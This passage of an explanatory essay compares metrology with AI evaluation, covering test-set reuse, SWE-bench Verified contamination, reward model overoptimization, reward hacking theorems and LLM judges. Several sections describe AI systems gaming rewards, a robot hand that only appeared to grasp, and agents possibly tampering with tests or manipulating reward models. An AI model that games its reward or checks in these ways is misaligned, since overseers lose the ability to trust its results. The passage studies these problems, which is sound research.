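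Uher wants psychologists to let people describe their experiences in their own words and to ask them how they interpreted the questions. She believes this could lead to a genuine counterpart to measurement for individuals, though not to a standard scale that works for everyone.

### Calibrating by experiment

Some psychologists think they can already calibrate their measures. Bach (2023), in *Psychometrics in experimental psychology*, accepts that psychology can't have a material standard like the old metal kilogram. But metrologists have been moving from objects to experiments as their standards since the 1960s. Psychologists can do something similar if they know how to change the thing they want to measure, by changing it and seeing which measure best recovers the change.

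*Experiment-based calibration* (Mancinelli and Bach, 2026) illustrates this with nine existing datasets on fear. Volunteers saw one signal that predicted an electric shock and another that predicted no shock. They should fear the first more, so researchers can rank measures of fear by how well they separate the two signals, without knowing how afraid anyone was. The measures compared were skin conductance, pupil size, breathing and heart rhythm.

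Heart rhythm did best overall. To detect a drug that halved the learned fear, researchers would need 52 people per group with heart rhythm and 96 with skin conductance. But heart rhythm was the worst of the four measures in the largest data set, which had 68 people, so the ranking is less certain. Mancinelli and Bach also note that nobody had designed these experiments for calibration.

The two signals serve the same purpose as the test pulses that IBM's physicists sent into their bar. If a measure responds when experimenters change how afraid people are, that is some reason to attribute its readings to fear, which partly meets Uher's first criterion. The method doesn't help meet the second, because it ranks measures without providing a unit of fear. It also works only for things that experimenters can change, and they can't ethically make volunteers depressed. They could use a treatment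 that relieves depression, but the evidence that such treatments work comes largely from trials that used depression scales.

Luchetti gives a historical reason not to reject an imperfect standard too soon. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner set out to measure the strength of sensations, using the smallest difference a person can notice as his unit. He assumed that all such differences feel equally large. He could not test this, and later research disproved it, but his unit had allowed psychologists to make the precise predictions that exposed the mistake. Luchetti warns against expecting the same success from questionnaires, because Fechner could relate sensations to physical stimuli, whereas answers to a questionnaire depend on interpretation.

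A more modest defence is that many uses of a test do not require precise measurement. Sijtsma and colleagues observe in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that test results are often used to make yes-or-no decisions or to sort people into a few broad levels. A doctor who uses the PHQ-9 to decide whom to examine further needs most seriously depressed patients to score above the cut-off. It doesn't matter to her whether a score of 20 represents twice as much depression as a score of 10.

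### What the lack of a physical quantity costs

Uher is right that, without a unit, depression scores cannot show that a patient whose score drops from 20 to 10 is half as depressed, or that a drop from 20 to 15 is the same improvement as a drop from 10 to 5. But researchers can still establish a narrower claim, that people above a certain score are more likely to go to hospital, and state how often that prediction is wrong. Uher grants that scores have predictive power, so part of the dispute is about whether to call this measurement.

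The lack of a physical quantity does not justify the strict form of premise (1) either. Uher's own evidence counts against it, because she and others found, without a better depression scale, that people read the same question in different ways and that patients change how they rate themselves.

Agreement between depression questionnaires proves less than agreement between a silicon sphere and a Kibble balance, which work in different ways, because the questionnaires all rely on people to interpret words. Comparing a scale with outcomes such as sick leave helps only so much. Those outcomes have many causes, so it is hard to rule out that the scale measures general distress rather than depression. If "depression" covers several different conditions, more data will not show which of them the scale should measure until people decide what they mean by the word. The same may be true of what people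 intend an AI system to do.

Even the narrower claims could fail if a health service paid clinics for every patient whose score fell below 10, because some clinics might coach patients on their answers.

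## Machine-learning test sets used many times

Machine-learning researchers adapt to their tests mostly by accident, whereas a clinic that coached its patients on a depression scale would be doing so on purpose. Statisticians have worked out how much error the researchers' accidental adaptation can cause.

Researchers measure how well a model recognises images by testing it on labelled images they set aside before training, called a held-out test set or holdout. The target is the model's accuracy on all images of that kind, and the proxy is its accuracy on the few thousand in the test set. If nothing about the test set has influenced the model, the two differ only by chance in which images were picked.

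In practice, researchers look at the score, change the model and test it again on the same images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls a choice adaptive if it depends on earlier results from the same data. A researcher who designs each model after seeing the previous scores is making adaptive choices, while the choices are fixed if the researcher lists 1,000 models before testing any of them.

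### 1,000 models on 10,000 items

Take a test set of n = 10,000 items. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k models, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n).

ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models, so with 95 per cent confidence all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. For a million models, ε is only 3.0 points, because k appears inside a logarithm.

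Adaptive questions can do far more damage. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, and a researcher submits 1,000 models that guess at random. Each typically scores within about half a point of 50 per cent. She reverses every answer of the models that scored below 50, so all 1,000 now score slightly above chance on the test items, averaging 50.4 per cent. Her final model takes a majority vote of the 1,000. The small advantages add up while the errors largely cancel, so the vote is right on about 60 per cent of the test items, but it is still right on only half of new items.

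The bound of 2.3 points holds for the 1,000 guessers, whose scores are close to the truth. It doesn't cover the vote, because the researcher used those scores to build the vote. Depending on which models she reversed, she could have built any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different votes. A bound that covers them all needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in place of k, and the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 693, so ε rises to 19 points.

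A researcher who uses the exact scores and adapts at every step has even more possibilities. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the error for k fixed models and n test items as of order √(log k / n), and notes that a simple adaptive strategy can produce a bias as large as √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, √(k/n) is about 32 percentage points. This figure leaves out constants, so it shows how fast the problem can grow but does not predict the error of a particular strategy, such as the vote, which gained 10 points.

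### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues showed how to limit the damage by restricting what researchers learn from each test. In their method, called Thresholdout, the researcher can see the training data but not the holdout. An algorithm compares each model's accuracy on the two sets. If the gap is smaller than a threshold with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, and the researcher learns only that this figure was about right. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout answers, the algorithm stops answering altogether.

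The noise works because the majority vote relied on score differences of about half a point. With several points of noise in every score, the researcher would reverse the wrong models almost as often as the right ones.

With this method, the number of test items needed for an error of τ grows roughly as √k/τ² when every query uses up some of the budget. The error is therefore of order k^(1/4)/√n, or about 6 points for 1,000 queries and 10,000 items. This estimate also leaves out constants and logarithms, which are enormous here. For a budget of 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, Dwork and colleagues' theorem, taken literally, would require more than 17 million items to guarantee an error below even 100 points.

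Thresholdout did much better in their experiment than this suggests. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned the labels at random, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. An analyst kept attributes that seemed related to the label in both the training data and the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout of 10,000 points, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63 per cent. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate, with an error of up to 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

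Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm given n data points can correctly answer more than about n² adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years. Most test sets had no protection like Thresholdout, so the scores might have become nearly meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets the same way as the old ones.

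CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten categories. For the new version, the team drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, matched the original mix of search keywords and had two graduate students label the images. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the team collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid online workers, as the original project had, to pick out the images that showed a given object, and selected 10,000.

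Every model did worse on the new images, but the rankings hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9 to 72.2.

Chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop on ImageNet. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If adaptation explained the rest of the drop, they should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to tune them to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This comparison depends somewhat on the scale, since the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while the weakest model's less than doubled, so the stable rankings are stronger evidence against adaptation.

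Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They made three correctly labelled versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often the workers had picked the images. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test set for the version with the least frequently picked images, and 2 points higher for the version with the most frequently picked. How people selected the images therefore affected accuracy more than years of tuning did.

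The team could not rule out that adaptation had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. But even without a test set that they knew to be better than the original, they learned that the original's rankings were reliable and that its accuracy figures depended heavily on the choice of images. As with the kilograms, a reference can be good enough for comparisons without being accurate.

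### Why the worst case did not occur

Evidence from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, is mixed. Entrants get repeated scores on one test set, and the organisers judge the final entries on another. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites competitions with significant overfitting, meaning that scores on the reused set were too high compared with scores on the final one. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred competitions found little evidence of overfitting.

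One reason is that the models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A thousand similar models are therefore less likely than a thousand unrelated ones to include one that scores well by chance.

Researchers also tend to ignore a model that doesn't beat the previous best, so they use less of the information in the scores than the majority vote, which depended on every score. The number of categories matters too, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) makes the more general point that the damage depends on how people use a test set as well as how often. Recht and colleagues found little evidence in their data for any one explanation over the others.

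Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much such tuning inflates scores. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training and are supposed to tune on separate validation data. In each run, the team trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the combination that did best on the validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the inflation was 1.0 to 1.6 points. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods chose the same settings, so there was no inflation. A related paper, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), reports that excessive tuning did no harm in about 60 per cent of runs.

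Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, because it hardly changed the rankings. But the rankings can change if only some developers do it. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2 per cent and the runner-up 86.0 when the team tuned both properly. The runner-up would have scored 87.1 and come first if only its developers had tuned on the test set. The experiment used random search, which ignores earlier scores when choosing the next settings, and covered a single round of tuning. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that smarter search methods, or many groups using the same test set over several years, could inflate scores more.

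### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

These reassuring results come from settings where the test set influenced the models mainly through scores, which is often no longer true for large language models.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

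One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. One problem's tests required a specific function name that was missing from the problem description. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

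The other reason was contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model reproduced the fix for one problem from its identification number alone. The questioning model had the answers and could have revealed some, but OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

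The earlier calculations don't cover contamination, because they assume that information about the test reaches the model only through scores. A score on 500 problems has only 501 possible values, so it reveals very little about any single problem, while a published repair reveals the whole answer. Adding noise to the scores doesn't help if the model has already seen the solutions.

The benchmark was also small. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists results for 134 combinations of a model and its supporting software. The 95 per cent bound would be 9.3 points even if developers had fixed all of these in advance, and √(k/n) is 52 points.

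OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its public problems has also risen, from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent over eight months, and OpenAI has now audited that benchmark as well. The engineers who found the faulty tests did so by reading the problems and seeing that the tests required things the descriptions had not mentioned. They did not need a better benchmark, even though the need to check each new standard looks like the regress.

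Selective reporting causes a different problem. Suppose a developer privately tests 20 versions of a model on 500 problems and publishes only the best result. If every version has a true pass rate of 75 per cent and their errors are independent, the best will score about 78.6 per cent by luck. The inflation is smaller if the versions resemble each other. Dwork and colleagues note that this inflation is easy to correct when the full set of models is known and does not depend on the test data. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 versions can't make the correction.

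### Private tests chosen at random

Keeping the test secret prevents some of this, but developers can still train for the kinds of tasks they expect. A model might then truly improve at those tasks but remain poor at others that matter. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and distinguishes it from overfitting to a fixed set of items.

They prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks that omits some important ones, there are always cases in which the developer's best response is not the best model for society. They propose that the evaluator instead choose one task at random from a private collection and use the model's result on it as the score. The shortfall, compared with the model that would be best for society, is then at most

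4B × TV(μ, π).

Here μ describes how much each task matters in the real world, and π describes how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task.

The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the model with the highest expected score, given its beliefs. The theorem is useful only if those beliefs are close to the tasks' real importance. If scores run from 0 to 1, so that B is at most 1, a distance of 0.1 between the two allows a shortfall of up to 0.4, and a distance of 0.25 or more makes the bound uninformative. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator cares only about English-language tasks can still neglect other languages.

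A score from one task is also very noisy. Using more tasks reduces the noise, but if the evaluator reveals them after each round, the developer learns what to expect. For a developer whose initial beliefs are correct, Truong and colleagues bound the shortfall by 4B × m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed per round, this bound becomes useless after 17 rounds. The evaluator can counteract this by finding gaps in the collection, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. In a simulation based on an existing benchmark, the shortfall peaked and then declined when tasks were added this way, but kept growing otherwise.

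The proof assumes that whoever obtains a task also learns how much it matters, but it includes no method for finding this out. According to the regress argument, people lack this kind of knowledge about the target. Random testing can therefore discourage developers from exploiting a known gap between the test and the target, but people still have to decide what the target is.

### Adaptation in an error budget

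The regress argument's weak conclusion, about measures under optimization, is too strong for ordinary test sets. If a researcher makes a known number of queries and learns about the test only through the scores, the error budget can include a separate estimate of the error from adaptation. For 30 random combinations of settings on CIFAR-10, the experiments suggest an error of about 0.2 points. For 1,000 adaptive queries on 10,000 items, the worst case is on the order of 32 points with exact scores and 6 points with suitable noise added. Using an estimate below the worst case would require evidence that the researchers are not trying to exploit the scores.

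These entries cover only the difference between accuracy on the test items and accuracy on the population the items came from. Recht and colleagues found that a slightly different population can change accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, so the uncertainty budget needs a separate entry for differences between populations.

Nobody can fill in the line for adaptation if developers conceal how many versions they tested, if the answers have leaked into the training data, or if an agent can tamper with the test environment. Tampering may make the agent's score unrelated to the test items. Training against a reward model is also a problem because the reward model's mistakes are not the random sampling errors that these formulas describe.

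## Reward models judged by an artificial gold standard

A reward model's mistakes can be systematic, unlike the sampling errors in a test-set score. To find out how much harm they do, researchers need to compare the reward model with a better standard during training. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but it is expensive, and measuring small effects takes many labels.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by using another reward model in their place. Later researchers have also used this kind of artificial gold standard, which lets them study in detail how a proxy fails.

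### A model in place of people

The team treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Each smaller model was a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for human judgment.

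Next they optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training against a reward model, changes the language model itself. Gold scores took almost no effort to obtain, so the team could compare them with the proxy's scores throughout the optimization.

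To express how far optimization had gone, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the optimized system's answers differ from the original system's. For best-of-n it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. That is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two simple curves:

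- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero by definition. Roughly, α describes how much optimization raises it at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's faults then lower it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 for best-of-n (invented values), the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By the best of 60,000, it would have fallen to 1.16, although the proxy's own score would still be rising.

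The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues point out that this curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect, so the same value of d does not mean the same amount of optimization in both.

Larger proxies led to better gold scores. More training labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The team also optimized language models of two sizes. The one with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. One might have expected a more capable model to exploit the proxy faster, though two sizes are a limited comparison.

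Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original system. At a given distance from that system, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score. It only had the effect of stopping training sooner, although they warn that this result may depend on the exact training settings.

One result bears directly on the regress argument's weak conclusion, that nobody can know that a measure will keep tracking its target under optimization. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers. When they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, the formula predicted the gold scores well. Forecasting how a proxy would behave under stronger optimization than they had yet tried gave them bounded confidence of the kind metrologists have, but the forecast needed gold scores from the milder optimization. The team never found a satisfactory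 formula for the proxy's scores, which are all a developer sees without further labels.

The curves also give an estimate of how much new labels would raise the gold score. Suppose a developer divides reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model on new labels before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

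### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is correct only by definition, like the old platinum-iridium kilogram. Nothing in the experiment could have shown that it was wrong.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, besides the gap between a reward model and its labels, there is a gap between the labels and what people intend. They call the absence of this second gap from their setup the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the deceived viewers' judgments would probably also have given the trick a high score, and the trick would have counted as a real improvement in the experiment.

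The artificial setting may also make the proxies look more accurate than they are. All the reward models had the same basic design, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to be correlated. The two institutes that relied on the same German values for their silicon spheres had a similar problem. If the proxies share the gold model's mistakes, they will agree with it more closely than they would with people.

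Finally, the language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might do so, and advised caution in applying their curves to those systems. The curves are therefore good evidence of how a proxy departs from the source of its labels under ordinary optimization, but not that the labels are right.

### The best of 1,000 answers

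Part of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the proxy had no systematic faults. In the earlier example, a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error. Suppose both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

On average, the winning score is about 4.6, of which about 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. An error budget for an answer picked at random would give a standard uncertainty of 1, so about 95 per cent of errors would lie within 2 points of zero. The winner's error is larger than 2 about two times in three. The budget is right for the answers as a whole, but the developer picked the answer with the highest score, and a large error makes an answer more likely to win.

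A developer who knows the two standard deviations can correct for this by halving the winning score. The true quality lies within about 1.4 points of the halved score 95 per cent of the time. So the developer can still put bounds on the quality of a selected answer, but has to calculate new ones to account for the selection.

The winner's quality also keeps rising as the developer generates more answers, because extreme values of a bell curve are so rare. Only about one answer in 470,000 has an error above 4.6, but about one in 8,700 has both a quality and an error above 2.3, so the highest-scoring answers nearly always combine high quality with a large error in their favor.

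Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret their results. If the proxy's error had been independent noise of this kind, the gold score could not have fallen while the proxy's score rose. It did fall, so the proxies must have had other faults, which the team mostly attributed to answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length even after extra length stopped improving the answers.

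### Rare but very large errors

The reassuring arithmetic assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. It proves that some systems can then reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a penalty on the KL divergence. If the errors are light-tailed, the best systems can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is relaxed.

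A crude example shows why. Suppose quality and error are as before, but one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds a random amount between 20 and 2,000 points to its score. If any of the n answers has the fault, a faulty answer wins regardless of its quality, so the winner's quality is 0 on average.

| Answers generated | Winner's average quality, bell-curve errors only | Winner's average quality, with the rare fault |
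|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With the fault, generating 100 answers is better than generating 1,000, and generating 10,000 is no better or worse than taking a single random answer. In this example, strong optimization removes the gain but does no further damage.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed error. That is some evidence against the bad case, in which the error is heavy-tailed, but they note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world and that future sources of reward may have them.

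Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality. Suppose a reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for middling ones, whose quality is within 1 point of average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will nearly always be a middling one with a large positive error, and its quality will average about 0.4. If every answer had errors of that size, the winner's quality would average about 1.4. Making the reward model more accurate for the best and worst answers therefore lowers the winner's quality, because excellent answers no longer get the large positive errors they need to outscore middling ones. This problem can't be detected from a reward model's average error alone.

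### Whether every proxy fails

Premise (3) of the regress argument is that optimizing against any proxy finds the places where the proxy differs from the target. Several theorems come close to proving this, but none proves it in full.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if a system could change its behaviour in a way that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. To raise the proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more rewarded room, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so the owner is never worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic,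 it is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward by a point and lowers the true reward by a point.

The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, which gives an average proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. If it instead always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to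 the true reward.

This result applies to nearly every imperfect proxy, but it shows only that a harmful change exists. Optimization may never make that change, and the loss may be tiny. The definition even counts changes that nobody would worry about. A robot learning to wash dishes might, in principle, solve climate change, and the proxy would give it no reward for doing so, but the robot is very unlikely to come across this behaviour in training. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately optimized flawed proxies in nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in five.

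*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs if the optimized system has a lower true reward than the system training started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is based on whether optimization made things worse, which is what a developer most wants to know.

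*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it does. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, all of which use limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of these attributes. The paper's example is a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They optimize for the first two, since well-being is extremely hard to measure.

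Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy rewards. They also prove that optimization eventually pushes total utility below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough and if going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, a condition called compactness.

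The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak because it does not imply that anything gets worse in a particular case, since the omitted attribute may be unable to fall very far. Neth also argues that it is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

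His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, true utility is x + y, and resources limit the possible states to those where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing it drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility ends at about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world starts with 3 units of each, but a rise from 4 if it starts with 2 of each. The proxy, the target and the strength of optimization are the same in both cases, but maximizing the proxy does harm only when the world starts with the higher utility.

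Neth proposes a condition, actual balance, that separates the two cases. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). To apply it, people need only say which states are better, not by how much.

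His argument still depends on attributes competing for resources, which they may not do. For example, when students learn a subject thoroughly to pass a well-made exam, their marks and knowledge rise together. The argument also covers only where optimization eventually leads, not how quickly it gets there.

Premise (3) is therefore plausible for proxies that omit something valuable that competes with what they reward, but not for every proxy. A language model that already gives fairly honest answers might well be in the same position as the world that starts at (3, 3) if it is trained against a reward model that can't detect subtle lies.

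### Stopping early

Neth's example also shows why it matters when optimization stops. Suppose the system starts at (2, 2) and uses up the spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty. Happiness rises to 4 while beauty stays at 2, for a total utility of 6. The system then gives up the remaining 2 units of beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness. Total utility ends at 4.25, which is higher than the initial 4 but much lower than it would have been if optimization had stopped at 6.

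*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a rule for stopping optimization of a proxy reward before the true reward starts to fall. The rule requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, measured as the angle between them. In simulated environments where the researchers knew both rewards, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling. But it often stopped optimization too early, losing on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

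A developer who doesn't know the true reward would have to estimate that limit. Setting it too low could let the system go too far, while setting it very high would waste most of the benefit. Metrologists face the same choice when they state an uncertainty, but they have decades of comparisons between laboratories to guide them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as conditions change. People choose the attributes that currently matter most, let the system improve them for a short time, and then choose again. If the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, this method guarantees improvement until the attributes are about equally important. Neth objects that the method requires people to be able to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, in which case they hardly need a proxy.

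Neth prefers the simpler approach of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This only requires people to tell better from worse. He admits that even this can be difficult, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. The approach also assumes that the system lets people stop it.

### Accuracy before optimization and results after it

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the same answer as the people who labelled them. In the example with 1,000 answers, the reward model would have an accuracy of 75 per cent. If the errors followed a bell curve, developers could work out from this figure alone that half of the winning score was real.

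Adding the rare fault lowers accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points, because just two pairs in 1,000 contain a faulty answer. A test on 10,000 pairs could not detect this change, since its standard error is about 0.4 points. Yet the fault reduces the quality of the answer selected as the best of 1,000 from 2.3 to 0.8, because optimization selects extraordinary answers, which make up little of the test.

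Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing a language model against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings of a proxy with a gold model. For each pairing, they optimized one language model against the proxy and another against the gold model, then calculated how much of the possible gain the proxy had delivered.

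The correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for best-of-n. But accuracy accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in results after reinforcement learning, and proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different outcomes. Gold scores hardly declined under stronger optimization with one gold model, while they fell for nearly every proxy with another.

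Reversing labels at random may even make accuracy look more useful than it is, because this adds noise, while a real reward model may consistently reward length or flattery, which optimization can exploit. The gold standard was artificial here too, so the correlations don't account for the gap between labels and intent.

The team found only modest improvements to the test. Using five answers to each question instead of two raised the rank correlation with results from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Testing on answers from the same language model they were about to optimize gave no consistent benefit. The quality of the answers mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs contrasted a high-ranking answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the system towards high-ranking answers. For best-of-n, which changes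 the answers less, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative.

### AI judges that choose between answers

Some developers use a general language model to judge answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether such a judge's scores are good enough for choosing the best of four answers. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored answers to 5,000 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, a level many developers would accept.

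Choosing answers by these scores achieved only 21 per cent of the gain that perfect choice would have achieved over random choice. This was mainly because 74 per cent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variation in the labels was between questions. Some questions lead to poor answers from every system, and the judge can give all four answers low scores without identifying the best one. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs.

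The overall correlation is easy to inflate. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at close choices. Calibrating five judges by rescaling their scores to match the labels raised their overall correlations by about 23 per cent on average but barely affected their choices, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which answer comes first.

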